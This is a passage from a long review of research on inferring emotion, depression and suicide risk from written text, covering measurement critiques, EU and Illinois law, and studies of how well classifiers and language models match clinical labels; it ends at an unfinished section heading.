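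A reader needs no theory of expression to understand "I've felt low every day since March," sent to a friend who had asked. It could be a lyric or a line from a script, but people who feel all right rarely write this about themselves, so its specificity as a sign of low mood is probably high. Its sensitivity is probably low, since many people who feel low never say so.

"I'm fine. Do what you want" contains a first-person statement too, and after a quarrel it is probably false. The writer may be angry, hurt or just tired of arguing. The same message may be true when sent to a colleague who is choosing a restaurant. The objection about faces applies almost unchanged here, because the reader has to infer the feeling from how the message is written, and several feelings fit. A program that accepts the statement will miss the anger. Overriding the statement means trusting the program's inference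 over the writer's own description, and that inference will sometimes be right.

"Nobody would notice if I disappeared" could come from someone in distress, a teenager bored at a party, or a student drafting a line for a character. The wording looks explicit, but a reader may not know whose thought it is or how literally to take it. The surrounding text can help a lot. If the previous message introduced a scene from a play, distress is less likely, though writers do give their own thoughts to their characters. A counsellor or chatbot can also ask and get a new statement from the writer, which software scanning old posts cannot do.

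So the objection is strong against inferences from tone and style but much weaker against reading what people plainly say about themselves. The measured gaps between writers and readers are consistent with this, except for polite phrases such as "thank you".

One criticism of the face experiments also applies to collections of labelled text. People agree far more about a face when they pick a word from a short list than when they use their own words. They call a scowl angry when they have six emotions to choose from, but when researchers told them a story about determination or puzzlement to go with the scowl, they often chose that emotion. Some of the agreement therefore comes from the list. The readers who labelled GoEmotions had a longer list and could answer "neutral", which should reduce the effect, but they had no label for loneliness or exhaustion. Barrett and colleagues advise readers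 of emotion research to translate "accuracy" into "agreement", which is also good advice for reading any score that compares a program with observers' labels.

### Ethical critiques and replies

If researchers disagree about what an emotion is, a developer who picks one theory is also making an ethical choice. In *The Ethics of Emotion in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Stark and Hoey (2021) map the theories of emotion behind AI systems and the "proxy data" those systems analyse in place of the emotion itself. They argue against simply trusting computer scientists' claims that such models reveal what people truly feel. For instance, a system built on a fixed set of emotions will fit every user into that set, even those who would describe themselves differently. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they also want debates about AI to pay more attention to digital phenotyping,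 which infers traits or health from people's digital traces.

A developer could reply that a program can be tested without settling the theory. If the program predicts how people rate their own mood, as the winning SemEval entry did moderately well, its predictions may be useful whichever theory is right. This answers part of the criticism, but only for systems tested against self-reports.

*Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis* (Mohammad, 2021) deals more directly with written text. It distinguishes between the emotion a writer feels, the emotion the writer is trying to convey and the emotion a reader perceives. Mohammad notes that papers often claim to infer what the writer feels, and that this is perhaps the claim people most often misuse or misread. Many systems measure only how emotional the wording is, which may be adequate for customer reviews or a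 personal diary but not for every purpose.

Mohammad says that machines can never infer a person's true emotional state. He nevertheless thinks they can infer some aspects of emotion well enough to be useful, and compares them to translation software, which produces helpful results, and some harmful ones, without understanding the language. He acknowledges that people cannot fully determine each other's emotions either, or even their own. The practical questions are therefore how often a system is wrong and what happens to the people it is wrong about.

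The comparison with translation is less reassuring on that second point. A traveller usually notices a garbled translation, but an employee whom a program has marked as resentful may never see the label and would have trouble disproving it. Mohammad recognises that emotions are more private than search queries, and his fifty considerations include giving people a way to contest results. He also distinguishes studying how people express gratitude, which is acceptable in many contexts, from setting insurance premiums by inferred emotion, which many people would object to. Even when nobody acts on the labels, a system that recognises some ways of expressing a feeling and misses others can lead users to think the missed ones are abnormal.

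### Where the law draws the line

The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Its preamble justifies the ban partly on scientific grounds, citing the "limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability" of such systems. Reliability, specificity and generalisability are three of Barrett and colleagues' four tests.

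Article 3(39) of the AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data obtained by technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The ban in Article 5(1)(f) does not mention biometric data, but in 2025 the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* applied the same limit to it for consistency. Under the guidelines, the ban covers software that infers emotion from the way a person types, but not software that infers it from written text.

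The Commission's example of permitted text analysis is a program that assesses the tone of an article, which is very different from judging an employee's mood. But the guidelines also exclude from the ban, in general terms, any system that infers emotions without biometric data. On that reading, an employer who scored staff messages for signs of anger would not break the ban, while one who drew the same conclusion from typing rhythm would. Under the guidelines, the medical exception does not cover systems that detect burnout or depression at work, but a system that used only the words of employees' messages would not need the exception, though data-protection law would still apply. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and a judge could read the wider wording of Article 5(1)(f) differently.

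Since 2 August 2026, organisations that use emotion recognition systems have also had to inform the people exposed to them, according to the European Commission. The law firm Stephenson Harwood gives as examples a wearable device that infers mood and a game that captures a player's expressions. The duty does not apply to a program that reads only words, because the definition of emotion recognition systems covers only those that use biometric data.

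There is a reasonable case for treating text differently, because people have more control over their words than over their pulse or voice, and words can state a feeling outright. But the scientific concern in the preamble applies about as much to "I'm fine. Do what you want" as to a scowl, and an employer's software would process many messages like that.

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, as enacted in 2025, forbids licensed therapists from letting AI "detect emotions or mental states", even if the client consents. It does not distinguish between text, voice and face. The Act covers psychologists, social workers, counsellors and others, but its definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians, including psychiatrists. Each violation carries a civil penalty of up to $10,000.

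The Act separately bars companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts the therapy, but it exempts self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy. Its rule on detecting emotions does not apply to makers of general-purpose chatbots. Some other laws require chatbots to respond when a user expresses suicidal thoughts.

Therapists may still use AI to prepare notes and to analyse anonymised data on clients' progress, provided they review the analysis. If a client consents to AI transcription and says "I've felt low every day since March," software that copies the sentence into the notes is keeping a record. Software that labels "I'm fine" as suppressed anger is detecting an emotion in any ordinary sense of the word. A program that summarises the first statement as "low mood, several months" falls between the two. The Act does not define "detect", so a therapist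 cannot tell from its wording whether that entry is allowed.

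## Depression inferred from Facebook posts and written narratives

To diagnose depression, a clinician asks how long a person's mood has been low, and about sleep, appetite, concentration and how far the symptoms interfere with daily life. Few people mention all of this in a Facebook post, so a program has to estimate the disorder from what they do write. Early programs used questionnaires or public statements of diagnosis as the reference standard. In *Facebook language predicts depression in medical records*, Eichstaedt, Smith and colleagues (2018) used diagnoses from a hospital system's records.

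### Facebook posts and medical records

The researchers approached 11,224 patients in the emergency department of a city hospital. Of these, 2,903 agreed to share their medical records and social-media posts, and 1,175 were able to log in to Facebook and share up to six years of posts. Among them, 114 had a code for depression in their records and had written at least 500 words in posts before the date of that code. The researchers matched each of these patients with five who had no such code, using only posts from before the same date. They excluded one patient who had written too few words, which left 683.

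Software counted how often each patient used 5,381 common words and phrases and 200 topics (clusters of words that tend to appear together). A statistical model turned these counts into a probability of depression. The researchers trained it on nine-tenths of the patients, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until every patient had a score from a model that was not trained on their posts.

Predictions of depression from the words in Facebook posts had an AUC of 0.69, where 0.5 is chance. The AUC was 0.57 using only age, sex and race, 0.59 using only the length and frequency of posts, and 0.54 using only the times of posting. Adding these to the words did not substantially improve the predictions.

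The model was more accurate on posts written closer to the first recorded diagnosis. Among 307 patients with posts throughout the period, the AUC was 0.72 for posts from the six months just before that diagnosis and 0.62 for posts from nine to three months before it. This is a modest early warning of the recorded diagnosis rather than of the illness. Doctors often record depression well after it begins, so the model may have detected depression that already existed. Eichstaedt and colleagues also acknowledge that a diagnosis code may reflect only a patient's own report of past depression.

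The Facebook study concludes that its model roughly matches screening questionnaires. The comparison relies on a 2011 study by Noyes and colleagues, who gave depression questionnaires to 1,551 older adults and compared the results with diagnoses in insurance claims. The patients in the Facebook study were much younger, about 30 on average. More importantly, both studies treat the diagnosis codes as correct. If a questionnaire detects depression that a doctor missed, the result is counted as a false alarm. So even if the two methods agree with medical records about equally well, one may still detect depression better than the other.

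The choice of comparison patients probably also improved the model's results. The researchers left out 40 people with related diagnoses, such as bipolar disorder or recurrent depression, and 36 who took antidepressants without a depression code. A real screening program would have to score such people, who are among the hardest to classify.

The language that went with a later diagnosis was mostly what a clinician would expect:

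| Kind of language | Typical words | Strength of association |
|---|---|---|
| Medical matters | hospital, pain, surgery | 0.20 |
| Self-reference | I, me, my | 0.19 |
| Sadness | miss, lost, alone | 0.17 |
| Crying | tears, cry, pain | 0.15 |
| Bodily complaints | hurt, head, bad | 0.15 |
| Loneliness | miss, much, baby | 0.14 |
| Hostility | hate, ugh | 0.12 |

These standardised coefficients, adjusted for age, sex and race, are all small. None of the words is specific to depression, and the strongest association is with words about hospitals, which someone recovering from surgery might also use. *Evaluating the predictability of medical conditions from social media posts*, which linked the posts of 999 patients to their medical records, found that language improved on demographic predictions for 18 of 21 groups of conditions, and diabetes was among those it predicted best. Some of what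 a depression model detects may therefore be poor health in general, or the circumstances that go with it.

What a person writes about also matters. *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features* found that young adults' depressive symptoms were associated with the language of their stories about negative events but not positive ones. This association may not be specific to depression, since people who are anxious or generally prone to low moods might describe negative events in the same way.

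### Race, age and gender

Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024), in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, recruited 868 Facebook users in the United States, half Black and half White, with similar ages and genders in the two groups. Participants filled in the PHQ-9 and shared their posts. White participants with more severe symptoms used "I", "me" and "my" more, but there was no such relationship among Black participants. Black participants used these words more overall than White participants, and their use varied about as much from person to person, so a lack of variation does not explain the result. Five topics of negative emotion, including self-criticism and despair, were also associated with severity only in White participants.

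A model trained on White participants' posts produced scores that correlated with PHQ-9 scores at 0.39 for other White participants and 0.13 for Black participants. A model trained on Black participants' posts also reached only 0.13 for Black participants, compared with 0.20 for White participants. A shortage of Black writers in the training set therefore cannot fully explain the weaker correlation for Black participants, though more data of the same kind might help.

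Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in Black people's language, or may show in words or tones of voice that their study did not measure. De Freitas (2024), in *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, replies that Facebook is very public, so people who expect prejudice may keep feelings of depression for private conversations. He adds that the study used an older language model, BERT, and that newer models might interpret Black writers' posts better. The psychologist Ryan Boyd told Gupta, in *Language models may miss signs of depression in Black people's Facebook posts*, that standard depression questionnaires may work less well for some groups, such as Black men. If so, a model could interpret the posts correctly and still fail to match the questionnaire score.

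About 70% of patients in the earlier hospital study were Black, yet "I", "me" and "my" were among the clearest markers of depression, even after adjusting for race. That study used a diagnosis code recorded at any time for emergency patients in one city, while the other measured recent symptoms in people recruited online. Either difference could matter, and a marker found in one sample may not work in another.

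Posts also reveal a writer's age and gender, which are related to depression, so a model that predicts depression from posts may partly be detecting that the writer is a young woman. In *Head versus heart*, age and gender alone predicted depression scores with a correlation of 0.25, compared with 0.31 for Facebook language and 0.32 for all three together.

### How proxy labels mislead

Medical records and questionnaires are slow to collect, so many researchers have used proxy labels, such as self-declared diagnoses and forum memberships, which they can gather online without contacting anyone.

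A proxy label marks people who talk about an illness. Some of them have it, but others are relatives, therapists or campaigners, and many people with the illness never mention it. Suppose one depressed person in ten writes about depression openly. A model trained to tell those people from random users can do very well by detecting words such as "therapist" and "stigma", but at a clinic it could miss the other nine in ten depressed people.

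In *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019) tested this with schizophrenia rather than depression. They trained three models on proxy labels from Twitter and a fourth on clinically diagnosed patients. They tested all four on 20 other patients and 9 healthy people.

| How the researchers labelled people for training | AUC on similar data | AUC on clinical patients |
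|---|---|---|
| Followed a schizophrenia charity | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Stated a diagnosis publicly | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| Stated a diagnosis that clinicians judged genuine | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Had a clinical diagnosis | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The model that performed best on its own data performed worst on patients. Its AUC was 0.20, far below chance, which means it tended to score healthy people above patients. It flagged two of the 20 patients and five of the nine healthy people. One healthy person had joked about being "mentally ill" for using a phone in day mode, and the model had learned to associate such words with schizophrenia. Another model missed a patient who wrote mostly about travel and hobbies.

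The researchers' choice of comparison group made this mistake more likely. Following a common practice, they took random Twitter users and removed anyone who had mentioned schizophrenia. This nearly guaranteed that talking about the illness would separate the two groups.

With 29 people in the test, the exact figures are unreliable. Unlike the model trained on patients, the proxy models were also tested on a different platform from the one they were trained on, since 99% of the patients' and healthy volunteers' posts came from Facebook. That change may explain some of the collapse. Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020), in *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?*, studied depression itself and found that classifiers lost substantial accuracy when moved between platforms. They also found confounding factors in the data that can make a classifier look better than it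 is.

Even a truthful disclosure of a diagnosis may not apply to all of a person's posts. *Then and Now* (2022) points out that researchers attach a single disclosure to posts from periods of varying length. A person who announces a diagnosis in March may have been well two years earlier and may be well again by the following spring, but researchers label all of those posts as written by a depressed person.

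Better labels do not remove every problem. Tsakalidis, Liakata and colleagues (2018) re-tested methods for tracking people's mental health over time in *Can We Assess Mental Health through Social Media and Smart Devices?* and found that the methods barely beat the most naive baselines in conditions resembling real use. But in *Identifying signals associated with psychiatric illness*, models trained on Facebook data from patients with confirmed illnesses could identify people with mood disorders or schizophrenia-spectrum disorders more than a year before their first psychiatric hospital stay.

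### Psychiatric patients complete a sentence

A clinic can collect more revealing text by asking for it. Lho, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models and Text Embeddings for Detecting Depression and Suicide*, used the sentence completion test, in which a patient finishes 50 openings about themselves, their family, gender and other people. Their sample was 1,064 psychiatric patients aged 18 to 39 at a hospital in Seoul. The reference standard was a score in at least the moderate range on one of two depression questionnaires. (The study also tested for suicide risk, which is a different inference.)

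GPT-4o, given only an instruction and the patient's completions about themselves, classified 81% of patients correctly. But 810 of the 1,064 patients counted as depressed, so a program that labeled every patient depressed would have been right 76% of the time.

GPT-4o answered only yes or no, so its AUC is the average of its sensitivity and specificity. The published AUC of 0.72 and accuracy of 81% therefore imply a sensitivity of about 90% and a specificity of about 54%, meaning that GPT-4o found most of the depressed patients but wrongly flagged nearly half of the others. When the researchers added four worked examples to the prompt, the AUC rose to 0.75 while accuracy fell to 75%. By the same calculation, sensitivity dropped to about 74% and specificity rose to about 77%. The examples mainly raised the threshold for answering yes, although nobody had set that threshold deliberately.

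In this hospital, about 86% of the depression flags GPT-4o made without being shown examples were correct. If its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same in a population where 10% of people were depressed, only about 18% of its flags would be correct.

The best result, an AUC of 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90), came from a conventional classifier trained on embeddings of the same completions. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The classifier was trained on data from hundreds of labelled patients at the same hospital, so its advantage might shrink elsewhere. The language models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better.

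Two psychiatrists commented in Science Media Centre Spain's *A study shows the potential of large language models to detect signs* (2025). Alberto Ortiz Lobo said that results from people already in psychiatric treatment could not be applied to the general population. Gerard Anmella was more enthusiastic, since psychiatric assessment relies so much on language, but he thought clinical decisions based on such a model were still far off. He noted that ordinary suffering, for example after a breakup, can register as a depressive disorder on a questionnaire. Some patients, he added, played down their symptoms in their sentences, so the model missed the depression they reported on the questionnaire. A clinician can also miss depression when a patient does not open up.

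Asking people directly about their mood should reduce this problem, at least for those willing to answer. *Natural Language Response Formats for Assessing Depression and Worry* reports that earlier models predicted depression levels from Facebook posts with a correlation of 0.39. By contrast, it reports that programs have measured states such as depression and worry with high validity from people's written answers to specific questions. The SemEval essays had the same advantage.

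### When the interviewer's questions give the answer away

Researchers who want something closer to a clinical conversation often use DAIC-WOZ, a collection of 189 interviews. A hidden person controls the interviewer, an animated character named Ellie, by choosing from 191 set prompts. The labels come from the PHQ-8, a questionnaire almost identical to the PHQ-9. Models that read both sides of the conversation generally scored higher than models that read only the participant's side, and their developers argued that the questions supplied useful context.

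In *DAIC-WOZ*, Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024) tested that explanation by training models on Ellie's prompts alone. The models did better when trained on the prompts than when trained on the participants' answers. One type of model scored an F1 of 0.84 from the prompts and 0.72 from the answers, and another scored 0.88 and 0.85.

The prompts indicated who was depressed because the hidden operator could hear the participant. Ellie might ask anyone about a past diagnosis of depression, but a participant who said yes got follow-up questions, such as whether they still went to therapy. A model could rely on the follow-ups rather than the first question. Using only the second half of the interviews, where these questions came, gave an F1 of 0.84, compared with 0.60 for the first half. Burdisso and colleagues deliberately exploited the flaw by combining the models for the two speakers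 and reached 0.90, then the highest score from text alone on this collection.

The shortcut is informative because people who have had a diagnosis are more likely to have symptoms now. But that information comes from the participant's disclosure and the operator's reaction to it, so a clinician who had just asked those questions would learn nothing new from the model.

Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, found the same problem in two more collections. One consists of Italian interviews with 116 people whom clinicians had assessed, so a better reference standard does not prevent it. There, one model reached an F1 of 0.98 from the interviewer's words and 0.79 from the participants'. They also tested models on DAIC-WOZ interviews that had played no part in choosing the models' settings:

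| Model and input | F1 on interviews used to choose settings | F1 on new interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Longformer, participant's words | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Longformer, interviewer's words | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Word-graph model, participant's words | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| Word-graph model, interviewer's words | 0.88 | 0.62 |

The interviewer's advantage disappeared for Longformer, a model that reads words in context, but a small advantage remained for the word-graph model, which relies on keywords. More importantly, even a model that used only the participant's words fell from 0.85 to 0.59 (third row). The first set had only 35 interviews, so choosing the best of several versions can produce a high score partly by luck. *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?* (2026) therefore uses DAIC-WOZ to compare methods, and does not treat a good score on it as evidence that a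 system is ready for clinics.

### Group averages, screening and diagnosis

A correlation of 0.39 means posts account for about 15% of the variation in questionnaire scores. That is too little to assess one person, but it can be enough to track an average across thousands of people, unless the model errs in the same direction for a whole group. If a health department used the model trained on White participants to compare two cities, the estimate for a city with more Black residents could be misleading however many posts the department collected. Tracking one population over time is safer, provided the mix of users and their posting habits stay much the same.

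Eichstaedt and colleagues propose using a score as a first step in screening, with a low threshold, followed by a questionnaire or a clinician's assessment. Their model had an AUC of 0.69. If the scores of patients with and without depression follow bell curves of equal width, finding 80% of the depressed patients would mean also flagging about 56% of the others. Around 60% of all patients would then need the second step, so a clinic would do better to give everyone the nine-question form. The score could be more useful for people who have agreed to the analysis but rarely see a doctor, because they are unlikely to be asked about depression otherwise.

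None of these results would justify a diagnosis. Rai made the same point in Medical Xpress' *AI analysis of social media language predicts depression severity for white Americans* (2024), but saw promise in using such models to aid screening. In their 2026 survey of language models as psychological measures, Li and colleagues conclude that the models can assist under controlled conditions but cannot replace validated tests or clinical judgment when the stakes are high. A high score is a reason to ask someone how they have been, but the question is still worth asking after a low score, because a depressed person may write about unrelated things.

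## Language models rating suicide risk: agreement with experts

A clinician who wants to know whether someone is thinking about suicide asks them, often from a fixed list of questions. One widely used list is the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS). It covers five kinds of suicidal thought, from least to most severe:

1. a wish to be dead
2. thoughts of ending one's life, without details
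3. thoughts about how to do it
4. thoughts with some intention of acting on them
5. a specific plan, with the intention of carrying it out

Another question is whether the person has done anything, or prepared to do anything, to end their life. Patil, Tao and Gedhu (2025) reproduce the short screening version in *Evaluating LLM Reasoning for Suicide Screening with the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale*. Everyone answers the first two questions and the one about behaviour, but only people who say yes to the second question answer the other three. People count as high risk if they have had suicidal intent or a plan in the past month, or have shown suicidal behaviour in the past three months.

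Researchers who test language models usually cannot interview the people who wrote the texts. Instead, trained raters apply the C-SSRS or a similar scale to each text as best they can, and the researchers count how often a model gives the same rating. Because the raters cannot ask follow-up questions, a post about wanting to die that doesn't mention a plan gets the same rating whether the writer has no plan or left it out. A model that agrees with the raters may therefore share their mistakes about the writer. The ratings also don't show who later attempted suicide.

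### Reddit posts

Much of this research uses Reddit posts, and several of the tasks come from CLPsych, a workshop on computational linguistics and clinical psychology. At the 2018 workshop, Shing and colleagues compared how experts, crowdworkers and programs assess suicide risk from online posts. In the workshop's 2019 shared task, teams competed on the same data to predict the degree of risk in Reddit posts. The 2024 task concerned the evidence of risk in a post, according to *Beyond Final-Token Classification* (Li, Li and Gao, 2026).

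In a study by Patil and colleagues, psychologists and two trained C-SSRS assessors scored about 1,200 short posts from r/SuicideWatch, a forum where people write about suicidal thoughts. Scores ran from 0 (irrelevant) to 6 (suicidal behaviour). The raters agreed well, with a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Of five language models from 2024 and early 2025, Claude 3 Sonnet did best, matching the experts' score on 73% of the posts. Gemini 1.5 Pro matched it on 60%, and an older kind of classifier on 56%.

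Patil and colleagues correctly point out that most wrong scores were only one level off, but this slightly understates the errors. Claude's scores differed from the experts' by an average of 0.45 of a level across all posts. Because it got only 27% of posts wrong, its average wrong score was about 1.7 levels off, so a fair number must have been off by two levels or more.

A newer competition, the IEEE BigData Cup 2026, has only four levels: indicator, ideation, behaviour and attempt. Li, Li and Gao trained a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters on the competition's 1,635 labelled posts by 153 people, and tested it on people whose posts it had not seen. Its F1, weighted by the number of posts at each level, was 0.84. That figure can't be compared with the 73%, because this competition has fewer levels and different posts. The model recognised 74% of the posts that described an attempt, the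 highest level, and rated the other 26% too low. It had few such posts to learn from, since the whole collection has only 114.

### Transcripts from crisis lines

Crisis-line conversations are closer to what a deployed system would read, because a counsellor answers and asks questions. *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* (Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) used 100 transcripts from krisenchat, a German text service for young people. All the writers were female and at least 14. Four experts in counselling on suicide and self-harm rated the transcripts on the Nurses' Global Assessment of Suicide Risk. Unlike the C-SSRS, this scale adds up 16 risk factors, including hopelessness, bereavement, a stressful event, past attempts and a suicide plan. A total of 9 to 11 means high risk, and 12 or more means very high risk.

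The researchers gave the transcripts to Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, an open model that is now old. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, for which chance is 0.5. The appendix to an earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models in Automated Suicide Risk Factor Monitoring*, reports a balanced accuracy of 0.56 to 0.63 for high risk, depending on the prompt. The model did best when asked to reason step by step, finding 44% of the high-risk conversations and wrongly flagging 19% of the others. The sample had 25 conversations at each of four risk levels, so about 44% of its high-risk labels were right, compared with 25% for random labels.

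In the published article, *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings*, few-shot prompting did best, with balanced accuracy between 0.54 and 0.71. In the appendix, the same kind of prompt did worse than step-by-step reasoning at every risk level. Because the best type of prompt changed between two versions of one study, the differences between prompts are probably unreliable. The model rated risk levels poorly in both versions.

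The appendix also shows where the model made errors. The ranges below cover the three kinds of prompt, and Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among the experts.

| Risk factor | Agreement among experts | Model's sensitivity | Model's specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal ideation | 0.84 | 56% to 70% | 83% to 100% |
| Suicide plan | 1.00 | 22% to 34% | 92% to 97% |
| Past attempts | 0.88 | 24% to 37% | 93% to 100% |
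| Depression | 0.75 | 79% to 85% | 15% to 44% |
| Hopelessness | 0.62 | 77% to 88% | 10% to 23% |

The model found hopelessness in almost every conversation, including more than three-quarters of those where the experts saw none. It also missed about two-thirds or more of the suicide plans, on which the experts agreed perfectly. It may have missed them because the researchers used retrieval, in which software selects passages for the model to read. If a girl mentioned a plan once in a long conversation, the software may not have selected that sentence.

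Despite these problems, with its randomness turned off and a plain prompt, the model gave identical high-risk ratings every time, so a crisis line that checked only whether it repeated its answers would have found nothing wrong.

Ma, El Hachem and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls*, got much better results from models they trained for the task. They worked with Embrace, which runs Lebanon's national suicide prevention lifeline. To protect callers, software inside the helpline transcribed the recordings and removed names, and the researchers received only the text.

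The reference standard here is better than a reader's rating because the operators asked callers the C-SSRS questions during the call. The researchers turned the answers into two yes-or-no labels. A call was "at risk" if the caller reported a wish to be dead or suicidal thoughts without details, and "high risk" if the caller reported thinking about a method, an intention to act or a plan. Many calls had both labels. The researchers trained models on the Arabic transcripts and on a machine translation into English, then tested them on calls held back from training.

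| Model and text | High-risk calls found, of 18 | False alarms, of 42 | At-risk calls found, of 39 | False alarms, of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, English, trained | 16 | 6 | 30 | 9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, English, untrained | 11 | 6 | 15 | 8 |
| AceGPT 70B, Arabic, trained | 12 | 3 | 29 | 10 |
| AceGPT 70B, Arabic, untrained | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Training made a large difference, especially for the Arabic model, which without it had answered "no" to every high-risk question. The gap between 16 and 12 calls is less informative because there were only 18 high-risk calls. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is 67% to 97% for the English model and 44% to 84% for the Arabic one. These were also the best of the five large language models trained in each language, and picking the best model on the same 60 calls used to score it tends to inflate its score. The other four Arabic models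 found between 28% and 56% of the high-risk calls.

Ma and colleagues used only calls of five to ten minutes, so their sample leaves out the longest conversations, which include some of the calls that matter most. They produced 987 transcripts but could match only 545 to an operator's record, and 383 passed all the checks.

A model may also be able to judge risk from the operator's words. An operator who hears about a plan is likely to start asking whether the caller is safe, and a model could learn to recognise that reaction, as models did with the interviewer's questions in the DAIC-WOZ depression interviews. Ma and colleagues did not test a model on the operators' words alone, so nobody knows how much of the result depends on them. Such dependence matters a great deal if the model is meant to double-check an operator, because the model would help least when the operator had missed the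 danger. It matters less if a supervisor uses the model to find calls for review.

Transcripts from other services may contain less information about risk. Guidelines suggest at least three questions to assess suicide risk, but crisis services vary widely in whether they ask them, according to *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk*. If no one asked about a plan, a model reading the transcript may be unable to tell whether the person has one, as with a Reddit post.

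### Taking away the context

In a group chat, the evidence about one person is scattered among other people's messages. For *SuiChat-CN*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected messages from 20 public Chinese Telegram groups about suicide. Software searched for about 3,500 explicit terms, slang expressions and euphemisms, and extracted the conversation around each match. This produced 13,312 excerpts averaging 19 messages each. The task was to sort the person who wrote the flagged message into one of six categories, including no risk, depressive emotion, suicidal ideation and suicide attempt.

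Two of the excerpts show why the surrounding messages matter. In one, a person used alarming words about dying, but a friend's reply made clear that the person had just lost a game, and experts rated the risk as low. In the other, a person used code words that looked harmless, but nearby messages were about life having no meaning, and experts rated the risk as high. Nearly 38% of the high-risk excerpts contained only indirect signals.

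The researchers measured how much the models relied on context by giving them the suspicious message alone. In a separate test, they kept the conversation but masked the words associated with suicide. All the prompts included a few labelled examples.

| Model | F1, full excerpt | F1, keywords masked | F1, message alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.764 | 0.745 | 0.734 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.751 | 0.689 | 0.707 |
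| GPT-5 | 0.720 | 0.701 | 0.692 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.711 | 0.751 | 0.723 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.625 | 0.604 | 0.679 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on the task | 0.842 | 0.816 | 0.749 |

Wang and colleagues' results on the value of context are mixed, although they conclude that it is essential and that every model does worse without it. Without the conversation, the scores of GPT-5 and Gemini fell by only about 0.03, and those of GLM-5.1 and the untrained Qwen3-32B rose. The case for context is stronger among the seven models that the team trained on the task. Removing the conversation lowered their scores by 0.06 on average, compared with 0.02 for masking the keywords. Models seem to need training to use a rambling group conversation, and without training the extra messages can lower their scores.

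The labels probably make the task look easier than it is. Three psychology graduate students labelled a pilot set, and their agreement rose from 0.57 to 0.73 as the team rewrote the instructions, later reaching 0.84 to 0.88. But 17 language models voted on 11,189 conversations, and the researchers dropped the 36% in which no label won a two-thirds majority. Those are presumably the ambiguous conversations, which a real system could not skip. Where the models' votes supplied the label, a high score shows agreement with other models more than with an expert.

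Wang and colleagues also showed eight models only the opening part of each conversation. The models recognised harmless conversations from the first 30%, but recognised most suicide attempts only after reading nearly the whole conversation. A system that rates a conversation only once, near the start, would therefore miss many suicide attempts.

### Why the middle of the scale is hard

The German experts agreed closely about which conversations were low risk (alpha 0.92) and fairly well about which were very high risk (0.76). They agreed less about moderate risk (0.66) and high risk (0.60).

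Errors are more common in the middle of the scale partly because ratings there can be either too high or too low. Suppose that a rater is one level too high 10% of the time and one level too low 10% of the time. The rater will be wrong in about 20% of cases in the middle, but in only 10% at the bottom, where no rating can be too low, and 10% at the top, where no rating can be too high. Cut-off points also cause disagreement. On the nurses' scale, a total of 8 is moderate and a total of 9 is high, so two experts who disagree about a single risk factor can end up with different levels.

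The rest has to do with how explicit the wording is. "I have decided to end my life" directly answers one of the scale's questions, so a reader who takes it as sincere has little to interpret. "I can't keep doing this" could express a wish to be dead, exhaustion, or both. Experts have to interpret it using their beliefs about people who write such things, and those beliefs differ from expert to expert. A model interprets it using patterns from its training.

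The Arabic calls only partly fit this account. The best models separated high-risk calls from others (AUCs of 0.91 and 0.93) better than they separated at-risk calls (0.82 and 0.87). Ma and colleagues suggest that people speak directly about an intention or a plan, whereas milder suicidal thoughts share their wording with ordinary distress, which is common in helpline calls. But the smaller Arabic models did not show this pattern, and all five large language models trained on the Arabic text caught a smaller share of the high-risk calls than of the at-risk ones. High-risk calls were rarer in training, which may have made the models less likely to answer "yes", so that a call could rank above most others and still fall below the threshold.

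Even explicit statements are not always easy for a program, as Mixtral's record on suicide plans shows. Newer chatbots are better at this. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, 2026) tested how five models responded to 2,046 messages from public mental-health datasets. Several were generally reliable when a user disclosed a crisis openly, but all five handled indirect or ambiguous signs poorly. Some of the ambiguity came from the test, because each model saw one message with no history, and even an attentive friend might have had to ask what it meant.

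### Invented patients

Researchers also compare models with clinicians by giving both the same description of a fictional patient. In early studies of this kind, GPT-3.5 rated suicide risk lower than about 95% of mental-health professionals did, according to the review *Evaluating of BERT-based and Large Language Mod for Suicide Detection*. GPT-4's ratings of the risk of an attempt were very close to the professionals' average, but it rated suicidal thoughts as more likely than they did.

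*Effectiveness of generative AI-large language models' recognition of veteran suicide risk* (2025) compared assessments of four fictional American veterans by ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4o and Google Gemini with those of 42 clinicians. The chatbots rated the most acute case as less acute than the clinicians did, and the least acute case as more acute. ChatGPT-4o recommended hospital for all four. These models are long out of date, and four cases are too few to generalise much from. The pattern is still concerning, because a model that rates every case closer to the middle can look reasonable on average while being wrong about the patients for whom the decision matters most.

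### Scripted users

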